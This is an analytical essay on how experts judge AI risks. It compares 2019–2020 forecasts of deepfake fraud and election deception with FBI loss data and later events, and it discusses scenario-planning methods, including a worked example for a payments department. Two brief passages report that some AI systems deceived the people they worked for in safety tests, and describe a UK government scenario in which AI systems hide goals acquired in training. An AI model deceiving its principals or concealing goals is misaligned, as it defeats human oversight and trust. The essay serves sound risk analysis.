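The two groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. So most of the sceptics were far from certain that AI would turn out well. They seem to have expected slower change, which would give people more time to respond.

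The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often experts in general change their minds. The participants were also judging AI as it was in spring 2023, and some may have changed their views since. But the project does count against the idea that either side just needed to hear the other's case, because both spent weeks doing so.

The Harvard event of March 2026 was much shorter, and it did change some minds. Newcomers were the most likely to revise their estimates. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

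| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The remaining person knew nothing about the subject. The "experts" described themselves as such, and 20% of ten people is two, so the fall in their estimates could easily be chance. The overall trend is clearer, and it arises because an argument can change a person's estimate the first time she hears it, but by the fifth time she has already taken it into account.

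Before a Harvard talk about AI and extinction, attendees who knew a lot about the arguments gave about the same estimates as those who knew little. This doesn't match Field's finding that familiarity goes with concern. But the attendees had all chosen to be there, so people who weren't worried may not have come, however much they knew.

Soares also had the advantage of speaking first and answering objections himself. A second event with a sceptic as the main speaker would help show whether newcomers were responding to the strength of his arguments or would move towards the views of any main speaker.

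## How earlier judgements of AI-enabled deception compare with events

Judgements about AI-enabled deception are easier to check than judgements about AI catastrophe, which hasn't happened. Experts were already assessing deception in 2019 and 2020, when convincing fakes were still rare, and criminals and political operatives have since had several years to try them. Three sets of judgements from that time are detailed enough to compare with events.

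### What people expected in 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) brought 31 people together for two days to rate crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The university's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), credits them all with expertise in AI. The organisers' actual test was looser, since they invited people for their interest and expertise in AI and future crime. They had collected 20 possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and the participants rated them on four criteria:

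- harm to victims or society, including terror and loss of trust in institutions
- criminal profit, meaning how far the crime would achieve its aim, whether or not the aim was money
- achievability, including whether the technology was ready and available
- difficulty of defeating the crime, whether by preventing it, detecting it or making it unprofitable

Small mixed groups sorted the crimes on a separate grid for each criterion. Each grid had room for only a few crimes at either extreme, so the scores only compare the crimes with one another. The organisers added achievability to difficulty of defeat as a rough measure of likelihood, and harm to profit as a measure of impact. They ranked each crime by whichever sum was lower. Crashing a financial market, for example, would be very harmful and profitable, but participants thought it so hard to do that it ended up in the middle of the list.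 Multiplying likelihood by impact could have put it near the top.

Audio and video impersonation ranked first, with high scores on all four criteria. Five other crimes were also in the top group: tailored phishing messages, AI-written fake news, large-scale blackmail, attacks on AI-controlled systems, and driverless vehicles used as weapons.

The organisers expected that disbelief could lower severity ratings, so they told the groups to rate harm as if the crime had succeeded. This didn't fully work for one crime. Participants gave a low harm score to criminals hiding evidence from police AI systems, partly because they weren't persuaded that anyone could do it. They also found the crime poorly defined. The evidence is weak because it rests on the organisers' impressions of the discussions, but it is a real example of the mistake that the risk manager made on her form.

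*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, called the financial threat from AI fakes "low" at the time. At a private meeting in February 2020, more than thirty specialists from finance, technology and regulation had disagreed sharply about how much it would grow. Some ranked deepfakes among the industry's top technology problems and expected them to damage trust across the financial system. Others thought deepfakes were overhyped and expected existing identity checks to adapt easily.

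Because he had so little data, Bateman wrote ten scenarios. For each, he started with a crime that people already committed without AI and considered what AI would add. He thought AI could greatly improve some schemes without making them much more harmful. For instance, a Harvard student had spent less than $100 generating 1,001 comments on a proposed American regulation, and reviewers couldn't tell them from real ones. The generated comments made up more than half of those the agency received. But agencies give far more weight to comments from well-known organisations, so the effect on policy was doubtful.

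The third set is about politics. Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019) presented seven short stories by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson, who study communication and ethics. The academic version, *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, 2019), has eight. In one story, a veterans' group fakes combat footage to make its candidate look heroic. In another, campaign staff fake a video of Elizabeth Warren insulting white men. Diakopoulos and Johnson wanted the stories to be plausible, not merely possible, but they gave no probabilities.

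### The fabricated video call

The clerk's story closely follows a real case. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with a fabricated chief financial officer, according to *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which cites a CNN report.

Bateman had described this kind of fraud four years earlier. He cited a 2019 case in which criminals had apparently cloned a German chief executive's voice and persuaded his British subordinate to send them $243,000. Bateman wrote that a more ambitious scheme could use live video, and that victims might overlook flaws in the fake because video calls often look poor. The Hong Kong loss was about a hundred times larger than the 2019 one. The UCL participants also expected interactive fakes to come after scripted ones.

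Participants were less accurate about the victims. Profit was the lowest of the four scores for impersonation because they expected impersonation to work best against individuals, not institutions. In the Hong Kong case, an institution lost a great deal in one afternoon. But one case doesn't show how often institutions fall for such calls, and a spectacular loss comes to mind so easily that it can make such losses seem more common than they are.

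### How much fraud involves AI

The best source for a broader picture is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to give a separate total for complaints that mention AI.

| Reported to the FBI for 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints involving AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
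| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million |

The AI complaints also appear under the ordinary crime types, so the rows overlap. They account for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI complaint was roughly $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. This difference may reflect the kind of fraud in which victims noticed AI, rather than any extra losses caused by AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams. Those scams cost victims an average of about $118,000, with or without AI.

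The $893 million is probably too low an estimate of losses to fraud in which criminals used AI. A complaint counts only if somebody mentions AI, and the victim of a convincing fake may never learn that it was fake. The FBI says the figure could be an underestimate, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that many victims report nothing. But AI didn't necessarily cause all of the recorded losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's examples include fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as cloned voices. A scammer who used an AI-generated profile photo might have taken just as much money with a stolen photo.

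The FBI has only one year of AI figures, so we can't tell from them whether the problem is growing. Total reported losses from cybercrime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but most of that growth had little to do with business email compromise, the crime Bateman had in mind. In this crime, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. It cost American firms $1.7 billion in 2019, nearly half of all reported cybercrime losses. In 2025 it cost $3.0 billion, only about 15% of the total. If criminals using AI to imitate executives had been driving the rise in cybercrime, this share should have grown.

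Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes it largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. So even in 2025, one of the most profitable forms of deception depended on large numbers of people typing messages. This roughly matches Bateman's prediction that skilled criminals with carefully tailored schemes would take up AI, while many others would keep using simpler methods that already paid well.

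### A harm that dollars don't measure

Bateman also imagined criminals blackmailing people by sending them fabricated sexual images of themselves. He thought this would work well on individual victims but doubted that most blackmailers would bother, because bluffing was easier. Reported extortion losses rose only slightly, from $107 million in 2019 to $122 million in 2025, which fits his forecast.

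Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm from sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025, including 11,316 from people under 20, who lost an average of about $115 each. The FBI describes victims too ashamed and frightened to ask for help, yet a ranking by financial loss would put this harm near the bottom. The FBI doesn't report how many of the images were fabricated, so we can't tell from these complaints whether Bateman was right about how often blackmailers would use AI.

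### Were the judgements about fraud right?

The UCL participants and Bateman judged likelihood well. Within a few years, criminals had used live impersonation to commit fraud. It is too early to score the rest of UCL's list, because its 15-year period runs until 2034. The most successful entry is a poor basis for judging the whole exercise, because the top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons.

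Predictions of severity are harder to score because neither exercise predicted a loss in dollars. The UCL participants seem to have underestimated how much one impersonation could take from a company. Bateman predicted that AI fakes would be very unlikely to do enough total harm to affect the wider economy, since that harm would have to exceed most other kinds of financial crime. Losses from AI fakes are far below that level, at about 4% of losses reported to the FBI. Even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be well under half of the total.

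Neither side of the 2020 meeting was entirely right. Existing identity checks failed at least once at enormous cost, so they didn't adapt as easily as the sceptics expected. The other side predicted a loss of trust across the financial system, but the FBI's figures don't show whether that happened because they count stolen money. People might trust phone calls much less than they did in 2020 without any sign of it in the table, and reported losses could even fall if that distrust made people harder to fool.

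### What forecasters expect by 2031

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about deadly AI events, it also asked them to forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI. The experts gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Year | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
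| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main cause of future losses, saying that deepfakes, personalised messages and automated targeting would make fraud more common. Those who gave high forecasts thought AI favours attackers because people's habits and old computer systems change slowly.

In these forecasts, the typical expert expects fraud losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI advances quickly. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year, and at that rate would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The experts' median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion if AI progress is rapid, which is growth of about 22% a year. If progress is slow, the median forecast is growth of about 14% a year. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that rapid progress would bring losses of $93 billion or more, which is slightly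 above the recent trend.

They may expect better defences to slow the growth, or they may think the recent surge in cryptocurrency fraud can't last. Their forecasts for total losses don't separate these factors from the effect of AI. The $24 billion gap between the two 2031 figures is a better guide to how much damage they expect from rapid AI progress.

Even $70 billion would be only about 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, so these experts implicitly agree with Bateman about the wider economy. The first real test will be the FBI's total for 2026, which should come out in spring 2027. But that total will cover all kinds of fraud, so a figure near $31 billion wouldn't prove that deepfakes were responsible.

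### The election stories and the elections

There is no public evidence that any of the seven election stories happened as written. Two of them had Donald Trump facing Elizabeth Warren or Pete Buttigieg, neither of whom won the Democratic nomination. This is hardly a failure, because the two academics had to name somebody to make the stories vivid, and any added detail makes a story less likely. A fairer test is whether anything of the same general kind took place.

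In one story, a foreign power messages individual voters, threatening to publish fabricated images of them in an orgy with minors if they vote. In October 2020, American officials said that Iran had sent threatening emails to Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Those threats did not rely on deepfakes. In another story, Black voters receive a fabricated video of the civil rights leader Al Sharpton that directs them to the wrong polling places. The closest real case came in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

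A third story ends with Trump refusing to take part in any more debates after a faked recording suggests that the moderator leaked questions to Biden's campaign. Organisers did cancel a debate in 2020 because Trump refused to take part, but he was objecting to their decision to move it online after he caught Covid. A reader who checked only the ending might wrongly conclude that the story had come true.

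People tried to intimidate and mislead voters in roughly the ways the stories describe, at first without AI and later with it, so the stories were good judgements of plausibility. They included no probabilities, so there is no basis for saying that they overestimated the likelihood of these events. But readers who took them as predictions of what deepfakes would do in 2020 overestimated that likelihood.

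### Whether fakes change votes

People disagree more about severity. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. *On the same page?* (Weikmann, Wouters, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the view that AI-generated disinformation continues an old problem and that people exaggerate its risks, as they often do with new technology.

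Much of Bateman's analysis supports the same conclusion. He thought fakes aimed at the public would be most powerful when they reinforced a story people already believed. He also considered real pictures with false captions one of the most enduring and effective forms of online deception. In 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, spread widely even though it had been altered with only simple editing. If a false caption or a simple edit does nearly as much damage as a deepfake, AI adds little to the harm, even when millions of people see the deepfake.

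The reply is that the comparison with older fakes may leave out what is new. Unlike a caption, a chatbot can respond to a voter's particular doubts for as long as she cares to talk. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, one of the experts surveyed by Loth and colleagues, worried about people using chatbots as weapons once others depend on them emotionally. Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people's opinions by measuring those opinions before and after a conversation. Such an experiment measures the effect on people who pay attention to the chatbot, but not how many voters would choose to talk to it or whether they would still hold the new opinion on election day.

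An effect on votes is also very hard to detect after an election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fabricated video reaches one million voters in one state. One in ten believes it, and one in a hundred of those switches from one main candidate to the other. Those 1,000 voters change the margin by 2,000 votes. Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes in 2020, so this video wouldn't have changed the result there, but one six times as effective would have.

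The more effective video would still have changed the votes of only 0.6% of the people who saw it. A poll of 1,000 viewers has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would probably miss the effect of either video. A researcher could therefore find no detectable effect whether a fake decided the state or changed no votes. That result is good evidence that no fake moved large numbers of voters, but it can't rule out a small effect in a close race.

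Votes may also be the wrong measure of severity. In the story about the threatening messages, Diakopoulos and Johnson expected few people to stay at home. They thought the greater damage would come when the public learned of the threats and began to doubt the result. The UCL participants had a similar concern about impersonation. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. That harm can grow even if fakes fool hardly anyone, so counting successful fakes wouldn't reveal it.

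### What disinformation experts think now

Two recent surveys show that experts still take the political threat seriously. Loth and colleagues surveyed 54 experts between July 2025 and March 2026. To qualify, respondents had to link to a recent publication, project or public statement on AI-driven disinformation. Asked to name the most urgent risks, 78% of them chose election interference by deepfake video. Cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfake imagery tied for second place, with 46% each. (A heading in the paper gives voice-cloning fraud as the most urgent risk, but the data under it show election interference well ahead.)

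They also rated how threatening different kinds of fake would be, on a scale from 1 to 7. Video in politics got the highest average, at 6.31. In health, the highest was text, at 5.80, and in finance it was audio, at 5.65. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These experts worry more about election video than about fraud, even though fraud has caused documented losses of hundreds of millions of dollars and the effect of election video on votes is very uncertain. They may have been thinking of how bad a successful attack on an election would be. Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich told the researchers that electoral interference was his biggest concern because a society whose democratic processes break down can lose everything that depends on them. Someone could hold this view and still think such an attack unlikely to succeed, but a rating of "threat",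 like one of "concern", could reflect either likelihood or severity.

The choice of experts probably matters too. AI researchers and developers made up 39% of the sample, and people who work on disinformation, fact-checking or the media another 26%. Only 6% worked in cybersecurity, defence or threat intelligence, and the list of professions has no category for bankers or fraud investigators. About 12% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and those who were most worried may have been more likely to do so.

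The UCL participants had doubted that software could keep detecting fakes in the long run and thought that changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence. The answers from Loth's experts support them on this point. Of the five countermeasures the experts rated, technical detection got the lowest average, 4.57 out of 7, although 63% still gave it at least 5.

Weikmann and colleagues ran the second survey from January to May 2025. They questioned 47 academics, 29 fact checkers and 16 journalists, recruited mainly through an anti-disinformation network that the European Commission helped to found. Ninety per cent agreed that AI-generated disinformation will confuse people about what is real, and 69% agreed that it will undermine democratic debate. Thirty-two per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that it will disrupt political decisions, the largest neutral share for any of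 the survey's six statements.

Most of the same experts also agreed that AI-generated disinformation is part of the usual moral panic about new technology, while a third disagreed. These answers are compatible, because a person can think that fakes will confuse the public and that newspapers exaggerate the consequences. Journalists were the most worried that people will stop believing anything they see. Their average agreement was 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.85 for academics and 4.62 for fact checkers. Fact checkers handle fakes every day and felt the most confident about dealing with them, so they may judge the problem best. But they may also have grown used to it, or see only the fakes that get caught.

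Experts therefore seem to agree more about confusion than about its political consequences. But both surveys record opinions, so even unanimous agreement that confusion is coming wouldn't show how many people are already confused.

### Harms that the early lists left out

Bateman cites a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic, presumably made without the consent of the people shown. Yet none of the three exercises rated such deepfakes as a harm in their own right. Bateman discussed them as a tool for extortion, and Diakopoulos and Johnson discussed them as a way to frighten voters. The UCL list had no entry for them, though its organisers had allowed for acts that weren't yet illegal.

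This harm was already happening, so nobody could have dismissed it as implausible. It may have escaped attention because the exercises looked for threats to finance, politics and public order. The UCL participants also tended to rate crimes that hurt one person severely lower than crimes that affected many people less. They gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm score because it could only target one victim at a time, though they accepted that it is extremely damaging. By 2026, nearly half of Loth's experts named non-consensual imagery among the most urgent risks, so the early lists appear to have missed its severity.

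Every deception on the lists also had a person behind it. Bateman came closest to an exception, describing AI-run social media accounts that build up a following for months with little supervision, but they still wait for their owner to choose a target. The UCL organisers considered crimes in which AI is the tool, the target or a pretext, but none in which the system misleads people without anyone directing it to. In safety tests since then, some AI systems have deceived the people they were working for. None of the three exercises listed this danger to be rated, so they neither overestimated nor underestimated it.

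## Planning with scenarios of AI-enabled deception

Scenario planning helps an organisation check whether its defences would hold against several kinds of deception when it can't predict which it will face. A team describes a few contrasting futures and works out how its present plans would do in each. A plan that does well in all of them doesn't depend on the team having predicted the right one.

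Teams often start from what their managers assume. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, call this the "ghost scenario", the future that has to happen for the current strategy to work. In the clerk's department, it would include the belief that a familiar face on a live call proves who is speaking. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers turned up 15 such assumptions. Twenty senior staff then spent two days on eight of them, and the company had about six alternative futures within two months of starting the process. In one, climate change badly damaged the crops Fazer depends on, whereas its managers had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions.

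Ramirez and colleagues want scenarios to be "plausible, not probable", because they think nobody can judge probability when uncertainty is this deep. But a team that won't rank scenarios by likelihood still has to reject most of the ones it could write, often by asking whether they are plausible. Planners judge plausibility when they choose scenarios, experts when they check them, and readers when they decide whether to take them seriously.

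### Choosing which futures to write

For the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024, published April 2025), officials picked five uncertainties, including how capable and how safe AI will be. They gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13.

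Planners lose nothing by removing an incoherent combination, because it contradicts itself, but if they remove one that is only implausible, nobody will consider how bad it would be, even though it could still happen. They can also overlook a possible future by making the same assumption across all their scenarios. In the office's newer scenarios, more capable AI generally leads to wider use of AI, but officials concede that very capable AI might be little used, for instance if the law or restricted access limits its use.

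The Government Office for Science published those newer scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. Officials kept the method and nearly all of the uncertainties, but they now treat job losses separately from how widely people use AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. They had deliberately kept mostly favourable futures out of the first set because the scenarios exclude any new action by the UK government, and most of the experts they consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. The second set also excludes new UK government action, but it adds a scenario called "Augmented Growth" to balance the risks with some opportunities.

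The office's idea of slow progress has also changed. In the earlier "AI Disappoints" scenario, AI had improved only "somewhat" since the early 2020s. In "Slow Burn", one of two new slow-progress scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. A planner who used the old scenario as a lower limit would have prepared for much less capable AI than even the office's slowest new scenarios describe.

AI-enabled deception appears in new scenarios that otherwise have little in common. "Slow Burn" scores 4 out of 5 for security, but synthetic media in that scenario routinely spreads false accounts of major events, and hostile states use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters. In "Take-Off", the scenario with the fastest progress, AI systems hide goals they picked up in training.

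Canadian planners took almost the opposite approach in March 2025, favouring extreme scenarios for a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They chose extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and more often neglected. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five rates of progress, two degrees of human control and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, from which they picked five for the workshop. In two of the five, people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such control is highly unlikely, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

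They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would be too important for governments to ignore. Choosing scenarios this way keeps planners from overlooking a severe one because they find it hard to believe. But three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, so a department worried about stolen payments would find little it could use outside the two milder ones.

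### Asking experts whether a scenario is plausible

Planners often ask experts to check their scenarios, but the answers can be hard to use. For *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, a June 2026 conference paper, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti presented four AI experts with three invented attacks. In the first, an unskilled criminal rents AI-run ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In the second, a state combines AI with quantum computers to break encryption. In the third, an AI system plans and carries out attacks by itself.

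| Scenario | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI ransomware | High | High | High | High |
| AI with quantum computers | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Autonomous AI attacks | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Expert 1 found the ransomware scenario likely because criminals already wait inside a company's systems until it is about to move a large sum, then pose as a senior executive. This is good evidence for the impersonation part of the scenario, which needs no new technology, but weaker evidence that AI will also set the ransom and defeat the victim's attempts to recover the data. The single rating of "high" nevertheless applies to the whole scenario.

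Each expert graded plausibility in their own way, and the researchers then converted the answers to a common scale. On that scale, "high" means a high probability, "medium" means the expert expected the event to happen sometime, and "low" means the expert doubted an event that seemed somewhat futuristic or implausible. The scale therefore mixes probability with plausibility and sets no time frame. Three of the 12 ratings are "low", but Helgeland and colleagues conclude that the experts found none of the scenarios implausible.

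The researchers' final verdicts also differ from the experts'. They gave quantum attacks a medium probability and autonomous attacks a low one, partly because earlier papers expect people to stay involved in such attacks for the foreseeable future. But Experts 3 and 4, half of the panel, thought autonomous attacks more likely than quantum ones, and only Expert 1 clearly thought the reverse.

The experts' reasons are more useful to planners than their ratings. Expert 3 rated the quantum scenario low because he or she expected states to save such a weapon for wartime. A planner can watch whether states hold back. The choice of experts also matters. All four work mainly on AI, and Expert 1 described his knowledge of cybersecurity as general. Helgeland and colleagues suggest adding specialists in malware and digital forensics. A scenario about impersonating executives would also need someone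 who handles payments.

### Getting readers to suppose it has happened

A reader who finds a scenario implausible may stop reading, however carefully the planners chose it. *Sense-making Futures* (2024), a brief from the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, partly avoids this problem by describing many effects of one future instead of telling a single story. In that future, most people can't tell what is real online. For example, fake videos of chief executives' press conferences shake stock markets, and genuine recordings no longer help to convict criminals because so many recordings are fake. A reader who finds the fake press conferences far-fetched may still take the loss of reliable evidence seriously.

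The office calls this future plausible but not preferred, and does not assign it a probability. It also mentions two better paths over the next five years. In one, people's tools and habits catch up with the fakes, and in the other, tools and habits move well ahead of the fakes. The office asks officials which assumptions in their current policies would fail if doubt became widespread, a question they can answer without deciding which path is most likely.

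Cass-Beggs and da Mota more directly invite readers to ask of each extreme scenario, "What if they occurred?" Readers may not manage this, since people in the experiments on moral dilemmas kept doubting facts that the text told them to accept. Their doubts may also depend on what they find easy to picture. The Government Office for Science commissioned a small, quick study of how members of the public saw its first scenarios, and participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. A public panel might find the gloomier scenarios more plausible for that reason alone.

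### A rating procedure for a payments department

A planner can guard against most of these problems with a fairly simple procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Suppose the clerk's company holds $25 million in cash and wants to prepare for people impersonating its executives. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It gathers a panel of eight: the finance director, two payments clerks, a security engineer, a machine-learning specialist, a fraud investigator from its bank, one of its suppliers, and an office manager with no special knowledge.

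The panel describes the class of harm before anyone tells a story about a specific case. It writes, "In the next 12 months, someone poses as a person entitled to order a payment, and the company loses money." This covers the fabricated video call, a cloned voice on the phone, a stolen messaging account and a forged email from a supplier. The panel starts with the class because several unlikely routes can together make a harm fairly likely. There is no direct evidence that panels judge better when they start this way.

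A single row would combine minor and disastrous losses, so the panel makes separate rows for different sizes of loss. This example needs only two, one for a smaller theft that typically costs the company $400,000 and one for a larger theft that typically costs it $20 million.

Next, the panel rates severity from 1 to 5, assuming the money is gone and the bank can't recover it. For the larger theft, seven people answer 4 or 5, because the company would struggle to pay wages. The machine-learning specialist answers 2, saying the bank would have stopped the payment. He has answered a question about likelihood, so the chair rereads the assumption aloud and he changes his answer to 5. The clerks point out that whoever made the transfer would probably lose her job, a harm the dollar figure leaves out.

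The same instruction didn't fully work at the 2019 crime workshop, which is a reason to ask for explanations as well as scores. It isn't known whether rating severity before likelihood makes a difference, but it takes no extra work and gives people less chance to let doubts that a harm will happen affect how severe they rate it.

Each person then privately writes down a probability for each row. For the larger theft, the answers are

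0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1%, 2%, 5%

The median estimate for the larger theft is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.1%. The chair shows the panel all eight answers because neither average shows that the highest is 500 times the lowest. The median for the smaller theft is 10%. Based on the medians, the expected harm is $40,000 a year from the smaller theft and $60,000 a year from the larger.

The people with the lowest estimates then explain what they think would stop the larger theft, and the panel assigns a named person to check each obstacle.

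| Obstacle | What to check | When to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| Live imitations still look wrong | Whether staff can tell real calls from imitations in a test every three months | They miss one in five |
| Two people must approve large payments | How the second person checked, in a monthly audit | Anyone approved without checking |
| The bank would query the payment | Which unusual payments the bank queried | It let one through |
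| Criminals prefer bigger companies | Attempts on companies of similar size | Two in a year |

One of the clerks says that the second approver usually approves from his phone within seconds. Several people then raise their estimates. The machine-learning specialist could not have known about the approver's habit. Likely victims are worth including because they know such details and because they bear the harm.

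A check of this kind is necessary because obstacles can disappear. Participants in the Ottawa workshop wanted something similar for governments, with international monitoring of AI capabilities and agreed triggers for a response. But such indicators may not give enough warning. Imitations might improve a great deal between quarterly tests, and criminals have no reason to try their best method on a smaller company first.

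The larger theft stays on a review list, however low its expected harm, because it could force the company to close. The entry records the severity, the full range of likelihoods, the indicators, and a mandatory review date within six months. Listing the theft doesn't commit the company to spending anything, but if the likelihood rises, nobody will have to work out the severity from scratch.

Last, the panel looks for measures that would help against several kinds of impersonation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, which are useful in most futures, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The panel estimates what each of three measures would do on its own.

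| Measure | Impersonations it works against | Yearly cost | Expected loss removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the person back on a known number before paying | Nearly all | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Limit total payments to any new account to $2 million until a full check | Nearly all, if the theft is large | $20,000 | $54,000 |
| Software that detects fake video | Video calls | $150,000 | $20,000 |

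The panel assumes that ringing back would stop 80% of both kinds of theft, and that the limit would reduce a $20 million loss to $2 million. It expects the software to catch half of the thefts by video call, which make up a quarter of the smaller thefts and half of the larger ones. Ringing back is clearly worth paying for, but the software isn't, even though fake video prompted the exercise.

The limit is harder to decide on. Once the company rings people back, the larger theft is only a fifth as likely. At the median likelihood, the limit would then reduce the expected loss by just $10,800 a year, and it costs $20,000. At the mean, it would reduce the expected loss by about $39,000, and nobody on the panel can say which average is closer to the truth. The finance director buys the limit because the company could survive losing $2 million but might not survive losing $20 million.

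Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further and urge governments to start on both kinds of measure as soon as possible. They call the costs modest compared with the dangers, but their necessary bets include stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, and few finance ministries would consider the cost of those modest. The case for acting early is much stronger for cheap, reversible measures.

### Whether scenario work improves judgement

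The evidence that scenario planning helps managers comes more from testimony than from tests. Ramirez and colleagues report that Fazer's managers questioned parts of the strategy they had taken for granted, and that scenarios gave managers at Unum Limited, a British insurer, a clearer view of how key uncertainties might affect their decisions. The managers may well be right, but without a comparison group, these two cases can't show whether they would have learned as much from two days of ordinary discussion. Two of the four authors also work for the companies concerned.

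Experiments on scenarios have mostly measured how sure people are. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. That should help people who are overconfident, though a wider range can still miss the right answer.

Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested experts on long-range investments in their own field and found that using scenarios did not generally lower their confidence. An expert's opinion of an investment tended to rise or fall with how well it performed in the scenario she had just considered. After using several scenarios, the experts leaned towards more flexible investments. This gives some support to looking for measures that work in many futures, but it doesn't show that the flexible choices turned out better.

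In a related exercise called a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the future*, found that people explained an event differently, and in more detail, when they treated it as certain rather than only possible. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future mattered less. This finding fits the instruction to rate severity as if the harm had happened, although a longer explanation may contain more mistakes.

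The wording of the questions in a scenario exercise may matter as much as the exercise itself. People in the house-price experiment gave much wider ranges when asked for "surprising" values, so a planning team that wants to look beyond the obvious might do better to ask its experts for surprising scenarios first and consider plausibility later.

### Vivid stories and long lists

Scenario planning may distort the judgements it is supposed to improve, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Planners now have powerful tools for helping people imagine scenarios. Unum's strategy team, for example, used AI to make three-minute videos of life in Britain in 2040. Ramirez and colleagues praise the videos for engaging the executives and giving them a shared understanding of the scenarios. The videos could also have made those futures seem more likely, which would be hard to notice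 unless somebody had asked the executives for their estimates beforehand.

A panel can reduce this risk by recording everyone's likelihood estimates before showing any story, then asking again. If someone's estimate has risen, the chair can ask which part of the story changed their mind. If they can't name anything, the story's vividness probably caused the rise. It also helps to show people stories that can't all come true, as Unum did by presenting its ghost scenario with three alternatives. These precautions are sensible but haven't been tested on AI scenarios, and some of the effect may remain.

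Another objection is that long lists spread effort too thinly. If the company gave equal attention to 200 kinds of fraud, it would do little about any of them. But grouping scenarios by the harm they share shortens the list considerably, and entries on a review list need little time. Reviewing 40 entries twice a year, at 15 minutes each, takes 20 hours a year.

The complaint applies more strongly to lists of measures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list 11 "no regrets" measures for governments, from retraining workers to protecting whistleblowers, without ranking them. A government with money for three of them would still need to compare their costs and effects, as the payments panel did. Being useful in most futures is a reason to consider a measure, but many useful measures would do less good than spending the same money on something else.

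### Scenarios from the public and from language models

Language models can now produce long lists of possible harms with little effort. In the experiment by Fröhling and colleagues, AI agents identified 103 distinct risks from four AI products. For one product, only 24% of the risks that human participants named would spread widely through society, even though some participants could ask an AI system for suggestions.

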